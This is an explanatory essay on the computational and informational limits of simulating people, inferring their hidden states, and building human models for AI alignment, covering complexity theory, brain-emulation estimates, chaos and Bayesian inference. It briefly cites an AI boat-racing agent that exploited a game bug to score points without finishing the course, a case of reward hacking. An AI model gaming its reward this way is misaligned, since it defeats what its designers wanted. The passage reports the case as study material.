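# Computational limits on simulating people, inferring their internal states, and modelling them for AI alignment

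## What it means to model a person, and three ways it can fail

A human model is a mathematical description that predicts a person's behaviour or links it to the person's beliefs and goals. Psychologists and economists build such models to explain what people do. Engineers build them into AI systems that learn from people, because a system can't infer someone's taste in films from their choices without a rule that connects the two.

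A person's internal state is everything in them at a given moment that affects what they do next. It can be described in terms of molecules, neural activity, or beliefs and goals. An observation is something an outsider can see, such as the person's choices, words or brain recordings. Most models in use are bounded human models, which have limited computation and a limited number of parameters, usually fitted to data.

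### Four tasks

"Modelling a person" can mean any of four jobs, which start from different information and go wrong in different ways.

| Task | What one has | What one wants | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The person's present state and the rules by which it changes | What they will do next | A father knows that his toddler skipped her nap and expects tears by five o'clock |
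| State estimation | A model of the person and a run of observations | The probabilities of the possible hidden states | A woman hears her husband drop his keys and answer in single words, and suspects that work went badly |
| Learning the model | Many observations | The rules themselves | A new employee discovers over some months that the manager's "interesting" means no |
| Reading off preferences | A model and the person's behaviour | What the person wants | A daughter chooses a birthday present by what her father stops to look at in shop windows |

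Speech engineers have long treated some of these tasks as separate problems. They often use a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces an observation at each step. The problems in Oxford University Phonetics Laboratory's *The three basic problems for HMMs* include computing how probable a sequence of observations is under a given model, and choosing the sequence of hidden states that best explains the observations. Both require an existing model, which is usually missing when the subject is a person.

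*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes models that predict a person's behaviour from their goal and can be inverted to guess the goal from behaviour. A model that cannot account for behaviour when the goal is known will not recover the goal from behaviour alone. However, predicting behaviour accurately is not enough to identify the goal. For example, a shopkeeper may know that a customer buys cigarettes every Monday but not whether she wants to smoke or wants to stop. Inverse planning, the inference of beliefs and goals from actions, has to estimate a hidden state and preferences at the same time.

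### Three obstacles

Suppose a friend answers a long message with "ok". He may be annoyed or busy, and he would send the same reply either way. No computer, however fast, could tell which from the message alone. This is an information limit, which occurs when different states produce the same observations. A phone call would probably remove it, because a new kind of observation can distinguish states that the old kind could not.

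A computational limit arises when the data determine the answer but computing it takes too many steps. For example, 8,051 is the product of exactly one pair of primes, 83 and 97, and finding them by hand takes a few minutes. If the product of two primes has many hundreds of digits, the pair is still unique, but no known method can find it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Similarly, a record of someone's actions might single out one best explanation under a given model, but finding that explanation could take centuries.

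Modelling a person can also fail through underdetermination, when different accounts of what the person wants fit the same behaviour. For example, a woman who always uses the stairs and never the lift may like stairs and do what she likes, or she may hate them and have a quirk that makes her pick what she hates. Both accounts fit every trip she has made and every trip she will make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could not tell from this alone what the person wants. The observer would also need an assumption about how the person's wants lead to actions, which they argue observation alone cannot supply.

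One can identify the obstacle by imagining the others removed. An unlimited computer would factor the long number but would not clarify the "ok", which would take a better channel to the friend. Neither an unlimited computer nor a longer record of stair-climbing would settle what the woman likes. (The argument from behaviour leaves open whether facts about her brain would.) The distinction matters in practice because a laboratory that mistakes underdetermination for a shortage of data will keep collecting behavioural data that cannot settle the question.

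### What makes a computation hard

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size, n, which might be the number of digits in a number or stops on a delivery round. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and such algorithms are generally called efficient. An algorithm whose steps grow like 2ⁿ takes exponential time, and its work doubles each time n increases by one. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, whereas the fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

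*Tractability and the computational mind* (Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2018) shows how quickly exponential growth makes a method impractical. A table of every way n statements can be true or false has 1,024 rows for ten statements and 1,048,576 for twenty. The same table lists every combination of yes-or-no beliefs a person could hold on n questions, so a method that tries them one by one soon becomes too slow to use. But a large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. Twenty names can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion orders, yet a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly because a sorting algorithm doesn't check most of those orders.

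For many problems nobody has found such a shortcut. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is quick, for example, but solving a large one may not be. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for each of them. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. A problem is intractable if it has no known polynomial-time algorithm, a category somewhat broader than the NP-hard problems. Factoring is intractable in this sense, although Aaronson reports strong evidence that it is not NP-hard.

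A problem can also require an enormous amount of computation without being intractable. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that simulating one second of a person's life takes 10³⁰ steps, and that the number of steps grows linearly with the time simulated. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 32,000 years to simulate the first second. The same machine would need about 40,000 years to search through the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of a hundred yes-or-no beliefs. A machine a million times faster would finish either job in about two weeks. But doubling the length of life simulated only doubles the computing time, while going from a hundred beliefs to two hundred multiplies it by about 10³⁰. Better hardware could therefore, in principle, make the simulation feasible, but it hardly helps with larger searches, because a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more beliefs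 in the same time.

Intractability results describe growth in n, so they may not apply to people, who come in roughly one size. Aaronson concedes that, as a matter of logic, a claim about growth need not imply anything about a particular n. Szymanik and Verbrugge reply that although each situation a mind faces is finite, nobody can say in advance where the bound lies, and that assuming no bound is an idealisation like the point masses of Newtonian physics. Their reply seems right as far as it goes. An intractability result indicates how the computation required will rise if one adds more beliefs, more steps of planning or more people, but it does not give a running time for one person at one level of detail.

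Aaronson's thought experiment shows what such results can and cannot establish about imitating a person. It imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to a generous maximum length, along with the reply that a certain person would give to each. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle imitate the person by looking up the replies. But the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so it would be far too large to fit in the observable universe. There is no compelling evidence that every successful imitation must be this inefficient, and anyone who regards the brain as an efficient computer has a reason to doubt it.

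NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem will fail on some inputs, but those inputs may never turn up. *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions* (2015) observes that an NP-hard problem may still have algorithms that quickly solve any instance likely to occur in practice. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, collects examples of algorithms that perform better in practice than in the worst case. The simplex method, a 1940s procedure for maximising or minimising a quantity under linear constraints, routinely solves problems with millions of variables, although in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed artificial problems on which it takes exponential time. Sorting data points into natural groups is NP-hard under almost every precise definition of the goal, but simple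 algorithms do it well on real data. Researchers also once dismissed the kind of optimisation used to train neural networks as intractable.

These cases are tractable because their inputs have structure. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find a round trip through a set of cities within a given length, is NP-hard in general. It is trivial if all the cities lie on a circle, and Szymanik and Verbrugge explain that the difficulty grows with the number of cities that lie off it. Human behaviour has plenty of structure, but someone still has to show that this structure makes inference easier. Aaronson notes that almost all complexity theorists believe NP also contains problems that are hard on typical inputs, and modern cryptography depends on this being true. A proof that some inference about people is NP-hard therefore doesn't, by itself, establish whether the inference is hard or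 easy to make about a typical person. To find out, one has to analyse realistic inputs or try the algorithm on them.

*Shortest path queries, graph partitioning and covering problems* (2018) describes two ways to handle an NP-hard problem. One is to accept suboptimal answers on every instance, and the other is to insist on optimal or near-optimal answers but solve only some instances. A delivery firm can manage with a route five per cent longer than the shortest. Anyone modelling a person is usually in a similar position, since a forecast of someone's behaviour can be useful without being exact. But Roughgarden warns that for many problems, even computing a nearly optimal solution is NP-hard.

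### Rewards, policies and planners

Research on learning what people want divides a decision into three parts. The reward function gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, without referring to motive. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann include in it all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Suppose a chess player wants to win, looks two moves ahead and keeps losing her queen to the same trap. Her reward function is winning, her planner is the short search, and her policy is the moves she makes, which are all her opponent can see.

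The most common assumption about the planner is that people are Boltzmann-rational: they tend to choose what they want, with some random error. If R(a) is the reward of option a, then

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / sum over all options b of exp(β × R(b)),

or, more briefly, the probability of choosing a is proportional to exp(β × R(a)). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Say that coffee is worth 2 to someone and tea 1. With β = 0 she picks at random, half coffee and half tea. With β = 1 she takes coffee about 73 per cent of the time, with β = 3 about 95 per cent, and as β grows without limit she always takes it. When choices have later consequences, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put in place of R(a) the total future reward that a person could expect after taking a and then acting as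 well as possible, with later rewards counting for less.

The formula is appealing partly because it follows from a weak premise. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it as the most random pattern of choice consistent with a person settling for an average reward a little below the best available. The further below the best the person settles, the lower β is.

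The formula also relies on assumptions that may be false. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), it obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding hot chocolate to the menu leaves the ratio of coffees to teas unchanged. The paper also describes rival accounts of noisy choice that are no less plausible, such as random-utility models, in which each option's value is randomly raised or lowered and people then choose the best one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the formula but stresses that it models a person's failure to maximise the true reward, not learning or exploration, which must be added separately to describe someone still finding out what they like. A wrong β also distorts what a system learns about someone's preferences.

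### Why alignment methods need a human model

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Specifying what people want by hand tends to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score by crashing round in circles. Many researchers therefore try to learn the reward function from people's demonstrations, their choices between two options, the ratings they give as evaluators, and even the moment at which they switch a robot off. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices and apply Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a reward function given a choice is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that choice if that reward function were true. The last factor is a human model. Ratings are evidence of what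 the raters want only under such a model, and the same ratings can support a different conclusion under a different model. Similarly, switching off a robot is evidence against what it was about to do only if we assume that the person could have left it running and chose not to. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, and that most algorithms instead use some version of noisy optimality.

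## Why a body and brain cannot be simulated exactly

Simulating every atom in a person would take far more computation than any machine can do. An engineer who distrusts every simple account of how preferences produce behaviour might still want such a simulation, because it would need no such account. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms at body temperature, so a computer that started with every atom in the right place and moved them all forward in small steps should eventually show whether the person reaches for the coffee or the tea. Measuring the starting state is a large problem in itself. Even with that measurement and a fast enough computer, the forecast would probably go wrong within seconds, because small errors in the starting state can grow very fast.

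### Atom by atom

A body of 70 kilograms contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Atoms in a molecule vibrate so quickly that a simulation has to advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, which makes 10¹⁵ steps for each simulated second. If updating an atom took only one operation, the total would be

7 × 10²⁷ atoms × 10¹⁵ steps = 7 × 10⁴² operations.

The fastest supercomputers perform roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second. One of them would need 7 × 10²⁴ seconds, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ years, to simulate one second of a person's life, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. The simulation would actually take even longer, because calculating the forces on an atom takes many operations.

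This computation is infeasible but not intractable, because if a program calculates the forces on each atom from its near neighbours, the work grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

The estimate treats atoms as small balls with definite positions, which quantum mechanics does not allow. A system of n particles that can each be in one of two states has 2ⁿ possible configurations, and an exact quantum description assigns a number to each configuration. Fifty particles need about 10¹⁵ numbers. Three hundred need about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a general method for avoiding this exponential growth on an ordinary computer, so the exact quantum problem is intractable. A quantum computer could in principle avoid it, because it would hold the state in particles that obey the same laws. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008),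 a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests that the main obstacle at this level may be the quantum limits on scanning a brain rather than the computation.

There is little sign that behaviour depends on such detail. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a survey by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, describes how plants use delicate quantum effects to move captured light energy almost without loss, and how robins apparently use them to sense the earth's magnetic field. The survey reports no known evidence of anything similar in the human brain, although a few scholars have proposed it.

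### What coarser descriptions cost

Most attempts to simulate a brain leave out atoms. Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses, using brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spiking network model usually reduces each neuron to a single voltage that rises with incoming signals, leaks away over time, and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. A more detailed model divides each neuron into many compartments and calculates the voltage and flow of ions in each. A coarser model tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons.

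Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven such levels after a workshop in 2007 and estimated what simulating a human brain would require for most of them. The table lists six, with the time a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take to simulate one second of brain activity at each level.

| Level | What the computer keeps track of | Operations per simulated second | Memory (terabytes) | Time per simulated second |
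|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of 10⁸ groups, with 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ | 50 | A thousandth of a second |
| Spiking network | Firing of 10¹¹ neurons and the state of 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | One second |
| Detailed neurons | Voltages, currents and ion channels in 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 10,000 | About three hours |
| Metabolism | The same, plus the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | About four months |
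| Protein complexes | The same, plus proteins and where they sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | About 32,000 years |
| Single molecules | Type, position and velocity of 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | About 3 × 10¹⁷ years |

They call these figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". They put a question mark in place of an estimate at the quantum level. They do the same at the most abstract level, where a model would consist of a few hundred functional modules for jobs such as recognising faces, because nobody knows what all the modules compute. A molecular simulation needs a vast amount of simple information and only basic mechanics, whereas a functional model would need little computing power but would require its builders to understand what the parts of the brain do.

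Some researchers hope a computer can learn that understanding from data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes open questions about whether the model would be feasible or useful. Its accuracy would depend on the data, even if each run took little computation.

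Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives lower figures than most of the table. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent. These estimates are for performing tasks as well as a human brain does, given the right software. A program could play chess, write letters and drive a car as well as a certain woman without making her moves, writing her letters or taking her usual route to work. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about how much computation it would take to simulate a particular person. They also assume ample memory and fast connections between processors, which large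 brain simulations tend to lack.

### What researchers have simulated so far

Computers can now run spiking networks with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation used 11.2 million processor cores and sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A decade or so earlier, the Japanese K computer needed about 41 minutes to simulate one second of a network with 1.86 billion neurons, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023).

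The LineShine network has the size and rough layout of a human brain, but it does not copy any person's wiring. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used magnetic resonance scans to set how many neurons each block holds and how densely the blocks connect to one another. The individual connections are random, and the program draws their strengths and delays from bell curves. The synapses never change, so the network cannot learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists do not yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. As a demonstration, they compared a normal network with an epileptic one, whose neurons fired in more irregular clusters.

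Random wiring also reduces the memory a simulation needs. CerebroSim does not store its synapses. When a neuron fires, the program regenerates that neuron's connections from a random seed, which always gives the same connections. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 per cent of its previous level. Carlsmith mentions that the modeller Eugene Izhikevich did something similar because he could not store 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths. Nobody could use this method to simulate a particular person. If a person's memories lie in the strengths of certain synapses, no short seed will regenerate those strengths, and the computer has to store them all.

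A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that a network of 20 billion neurons, as many as in the human cortex, can run on JUPITER, another of the largest supercomputers. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said of the project that researchers can build a simulation the size of a brain but cannot simulate the brain itself (Tangermann, *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*).

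Simulations with more detailed neurons have so far covered smaller brains. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, hundreds of compartments in each, and 26 billion synapses. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that the supercomputer Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. The model left out learning and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole populations of neurons respond, and it represented sensory input to the cortex only crudely. Anton Arkhipov, one of the team's leaders, said that a simulation of a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but warned that running a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

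The mouse run offers a rough check on the 2008 estimates. Feng and colleagues put its speed at about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the 32 seconds of computing for each simulated second took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations for 9 million neurons. If each neuron took the same amount of computation in a human brain, the whole brain would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations per simulated second. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for neurons at this level of detail was 10²², which is surprisingly close for an estimate made 17 years earlier. The run also used less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's rated speed. Consistent with this, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized simulations are now memory and the links between processors, rather than raw computing speed.

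Simulations at the level of molecules are still limited to single, very simple cells. JCVI-Syn3A, the simplest living bacterium known, is one that biologists stripped down to 452 protein-coding genes. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* draws on 50 simulations of a minimal cell's 105-minute cycle of growth and division. The study's own model of DNA copying advances two seconds at a time and represents about ten letters of the genetic code by a single bead. The full cycle can be simulated because these steps are 2 × 10¹⁵ times longer than those of an atomic simulation.

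*Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* presents a finer model of the same bacterium, in which each particle represents a small group of atoms. The model contains 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules, but leaves out every kind of small molecule that lacks suitable parameters. The model cell is also only about half as wide as a real one, so it has about an eighth of the volume. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, which are much larger and more complicated than the bacterium.

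In their review of the field, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which reproduces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on features such as the accuracy of the wiring, the ability to learn, and neuromodulation. The LineShine model scores well on the number of neurons but at or near the bottom on learning and neuromodulation. No model they reviewed scores highly on every feature.

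### How small errors grow

If the brain is chaotic, faster computers would not make exact prediction possible. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two almost identical copies soon behave differently. An error that doubles every τ seconds grows by a factor of 2^(t/τ) in t seconds, and this growth continues until the error is as large as the system's normal range of variation.

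AI Impacts gives a doubling time for small errors of about 5 to 10 milliseconds in connected neurons of the guinea pig inferior olive, a part of the brainstem. At 10 milliseconds, an error doubles a hundred times in a second and grows by a factor of about 10³⁰. Predicting these cells one second ahead to within 1 per cent would require knowing their starting state to about 32 decimal places, and each further second would require another 30. This makes chaos mainly an information limit, because a computer can handle the extra digits fairly easily but no instrument comes near such precision. The random motion of molecules also disturbs the cells by far more than an error that small.

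Much of the evidence AI Impacts presents comes from a 2003 review by Henri Korn and Philippe Faure. The standard equations for a patch of nerve membrane can produce steady, regular or chaotic activity. Experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre show all three, although some experiments used stimulation unlike anything in a living squid. A neuron that helps control the spiny lobster's stomach operates close to the boundary between regular and chaotic firing. The retinas of salamanders and humans respond regularly to a slowly flashing light. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. This sequence of doublings is a well-known route into chaos, so the result is harder to dismiss as noise.

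In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated from experiments on living rats that one extra spike in a cortical neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it contacts. A simulation that misplaced one spike would therefore soon misplace many. But London and colleagues also concluded that, because the cortex amplifies stray spikes so strongly, the exact timing of most spikes must be noise. They argued that the cortex probably carries its information in how often neurons fire, which would make it easier to simulate.

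Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity reaches behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decision about a sensation, so a very small disturbance can sometimes change an action. But if the dynamics at even one scale between molecules and behaviour are not chaotic, small disturbances may average out at that scale and never affect behaviour. Something like this appears to happen in the smell centre of a rabbit's brain, where normally chaotic activity settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. Recordings from the human scalp are inconclusive, because some analyses find chaos in normal brain activity and others show that certain kinds of noise would look the same. The chaos is much clearer during epileptic seizures, when errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

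AI Impacts concludes that nobody could ever predict a brain completely, but admits it is hard to demonstrate that chaos carries atomic-scale differences all the way up to actions. The conclusion is well supported for individual neural spikes, but whether it holds for actions probably depends on the action. A stray spike might change which of two identical biscuits a man takes, but it is unlikely to change whether he goes home that evening.

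### How close a simulation has to be

The usual reply to these figures is that a brain runs in real time on about 20 watts, so its work cannot require 10⁴³ operations a second. One of Carlsmith's methods quantifies this argument. Landauer's principle in physics implies that erasing one bit of information at body temperature uses at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation in an adequate model matches at least one erasure in the brain, the model needs no more operations a second than that. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he doubts that the true requirement exceeds this limit.

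The molecular estimate is so much higher because it includes simulating every molecule's motion, nearly all of which makes no difference to what the brain computes. However, the energy argument does not identify the motion that does make a difference, and a computer would not necessarily be as efficient as the brain. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) reports an estimate that the Leonardo Booster supercomputer, rated at 6 megawatts (300,000 times the brain's power), could hold a spiking network with roughly 10 per cent of the human cortex's connections.

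The objection from chaos can be answered similarly. If a woman and her perfect physical duplicate were in identical rooms, random molecular motion would soon make them diverge, but nobody would say the duplicate was unlike her. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a softer standard, which requires only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model has to match the probability of each action the person might take in a given situation, but it need not take the same action the person does.

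*Faithful simulation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) asks how to specify this standard to an AI system that must scan a person's brain and run it on a computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, assumes that the copy will not match the original exactly and asks which differences to allow. A rule that permitted any change to a neuron smaller than the random effects of heat could still let through a large overall error, because the small changes could all go in the same direction. Suppose that a simulation has 10¹⁴ synapses and gets the amount of serotonin that each releases wrong by 1 per cent. If the errors are random and independent, they nearly cancel and the average is off by about one part in a billion, but if every synapse releases 1 per cent too much, the average is off by 1 per cent. Both simulations would pass a check that looked at each synapse separately, and Yudkowsky fears that a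 slight but systematic error of this kind could turn the simulated person into a psychopath.

In reply, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed testing the simulation as a whole. A simulation is adequate if a judge as capable as its builder finds it hard to tell from the original by its inputs and outputs. To measure this difficulty, let d be the largest difference between the person's and the simulation's probabilities of giving a reply in any set of possible replies. If each is equally likely to have written a given reply, the best possible judge will identify the writer with probability (1 + d)/2, which is 51 per cent when d is 0.02.

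In the discussion on Arbital, the site that published Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano concedes that a real judge as clever as the builder may still miss a serious flaw, just as no judge can detect a well-hidden message in an innocent-looking text. A person also cannot be put in the same state twice, because he remembers the first time, so the judge sees only one sample of what he might have done on each occasion. Important differences may also lie in situations that rarely arise. A simulated treasurer could handle ten thousand invoices exactly as the real one would and still differ from him in whether he steals when nobody is looking.

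Yudkowsky hopes that it would be enough to compare neurons and small patches of cortex. His reason is partly moral: a test that ran millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each might create millions of people and kill them. Comparing small patches could catch a shared serotonin error if the inspector looked at averages as well as single synapses, but someone would still have to decide which averages matter. Yudkowsky points out that one could describe a brain as a device for computing whether the number of synapse activations so far is odd or even. Nobody would mind if a simulation got this wrong, but the physics alone gives no reason to treat it as less important than the man's love for his children.

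Once people have decided what the simulation must preserve, they have to find out empirically which details they can drop. Sandberg and Bostrom's answer relies on scale separation, which occurs when large, slow events do not depend on the particulars of small, fast ones. One can predict what a computer program will do without following the electrons in the chip, because the chip's designers made its logic insensitive to them. Turbulent water has no such separation, so a forecast that ignores the small eddies goes wrong. Nobody designed the brain to have scale separation, but it may have it at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the chemistry, or at the level where concentrations can stand in for individual molecules. If the brain has no scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulating a whole brain is infeasible.

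Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop expected a sufficient model to lie between spiking networks and metabolism in detail, and two thought that it might at first have to include the states or positions of protein complexes. Models in the majority's range would need 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per simulated second, which would take the same machine between one second and about four months. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list how much detail is enough as an unresolved question. They do not know how much depends on particular proteins, on neuromodulators, or on glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They recommend studying this in worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies by combining wiring diagrams, recordings of neural activity and molecular data from the same individual animals. Models of the fruit fly's brain already predict how some of its circuits respond during feeding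 and grooming. It is much less clear how an experiment on a fly could show which details a simulation of a person needs if it is to keep the promises that person has made.

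## Estimating a hidden state from measurements

To simulate a person, an observer first has to find out the person's present state. Suppose the observer already has a perfect model, which gives the probability of every change of state and of every observation that each state can produce. (Getting such a model is a separate problem.) The observer then only has to work out which state the person is in now. This is easier than long-range forecasting in one respect, because the observer can keep correcting the estimate with new measurements, whereas chaos makes a forecast drift away from what the person does.

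### Updating a belief

The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state. When a new observation o arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s) b(s)

The sum is the predicted probability that the person is now in state s′, given the states they may have been in before. Multiplying by P(o | s′) gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The sign ∝ means that the observer then divides each result by the total of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

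For example, an annotator might label pictures to train an AI system, mislabelling 5 per cent when she is alert and 30 per cent when she is tired. She stays in the same state from one picture to the next with probability 0.9. Her supervisor believes with probability 0.8 that she is alert. He gives her a picture whose correct label he knows, and she mislabels it.

Before looking at her answer, he should expect her to be alert with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and tired with probability 0.26. Her answer is wrong, so he multiplies these by the error rates, which gives 0.74 × 0.05 = 0.037 for alert and 0.26 × 0.30 = 0.078 for tired. The probability that she is tired is therefore 0.078 / (0.037 + 0.078), or about 0.68. If she gets the next picture wrong as well, it rises to about 0.92, and if she gets it right, it falls to about 0.57.

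Now suppose she mislabels 10 per cent of pictures whether or not she is tired. The mistake multiplies both probabilities by the same number, which cancels in the division, so the supervisor's probability that she is tired stays at 0.26. As more labels come in, it drifts towards 50:50, because she is equally likely to switch in either direction. More labels or a faster computer would not tell him whether she is tired. This is an information limit, so he needs another kind of observation, such as how long she takes over each picture.

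If she made mistakes 12 per cent of the time when tired and 10 per cent when not, observing them would help him only a little in judging whether she is tired. Because she may have changed state since her earlier mistakes, old evidence loses its value about as fast as new evidence arrives. Even an endless run of mistakes would not raise his confidence that she is tired above about 70 per cent.

### Too many states to list

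With two states, each update takes a few multiplications. With S states it takes about S², which is manageable for a thousand states. But besides being alert or tired, an annotator may be hungry, bored, worried about her mother, or annoyed with her supervisor. Fifty such yes-or-no variables have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, joint states. Storing one probability for each would take about 9,000 terabytes. An update that considered every pair of old and new states would take about 10³⁰ multiplications, as many steps as a search through every combination of a hundred yes-or-no beliefs.

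A Bayesian network can describe the same fifty variables much more compactly. It has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. A variable's parents are those with arrows pointing to it, and a table lists the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. If no variable has more than three parents, fifty yes-or-no variables need at most 400 numbers. Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others, such as the probability that the annotator is tired given that she has made a mistake and stopped answering messages.

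The compact description does not make inference easy. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is essentially because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a host has to choose among thirty possible guests under conditions such as "Anna or Ben must come, but not both". The network represents each guest's invitation as a fair coin flip, and each condition as a variable that is true when the flips satisfy it. A final variable is true when all the conditions hold, so its probability of being true is above zero exactly when some guest list meets every condition. A polynomial-time algorithm for exact inference in every network would therefore solve every such puzzle in polynomial time. The result applies to algorithms that must handle any network, including those with all-or-nothing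 rules like these.

An approximate probability would be good enough for most purposes, and without observations it is easy to get. One runs the network forward many times with random numbers and counts how often the annotator comes out tired. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, traces this method to Henrion in 1986 and notes that the number of runs depends only on the error one will accept. By a standard inequality, 50,000 runs are enough to come within one percentage point at least 95 per cent of the time, however many variables the network has. (Coming within a fixed factor of a probability is still NP-hard, because that would reveal whether the probability is zero.)

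State estimation, however, always starts from observations, and these make approximation hard too. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Always answering "50 per cent" gives an error of at most 0.5, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than this by a fixed margin on every network. This holds even with only one observed variable and at most three parents for each variable. Huggins adds that the result probably extends to randomised algorithms, because a fast one that was right with high probability would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

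Running the network forward fails because the observer has to discard every run that disagrees with the observations. If the observations had a probability of one in a million, only about one run in a million is useful. Long records of behaviour are nearly always improbable, even when nothing in them is unusual. For example, a man who has made forty choices, each between two equally attractive options, has produced one of about 10¹² equally likely sequences.

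### Structure that helps

These results are about the worst case. A textbook chapter, *Probabilistic Inference*, notes that networks often have structure that an algorithm can exploit, and that the best understood kind is sparseness, which computer scientists measure by treewidth. To find a network's treewidth, we link every pair of parents that share a child and ignore the direction of the arrows. We then put the variables into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. Any two linked variables must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible.

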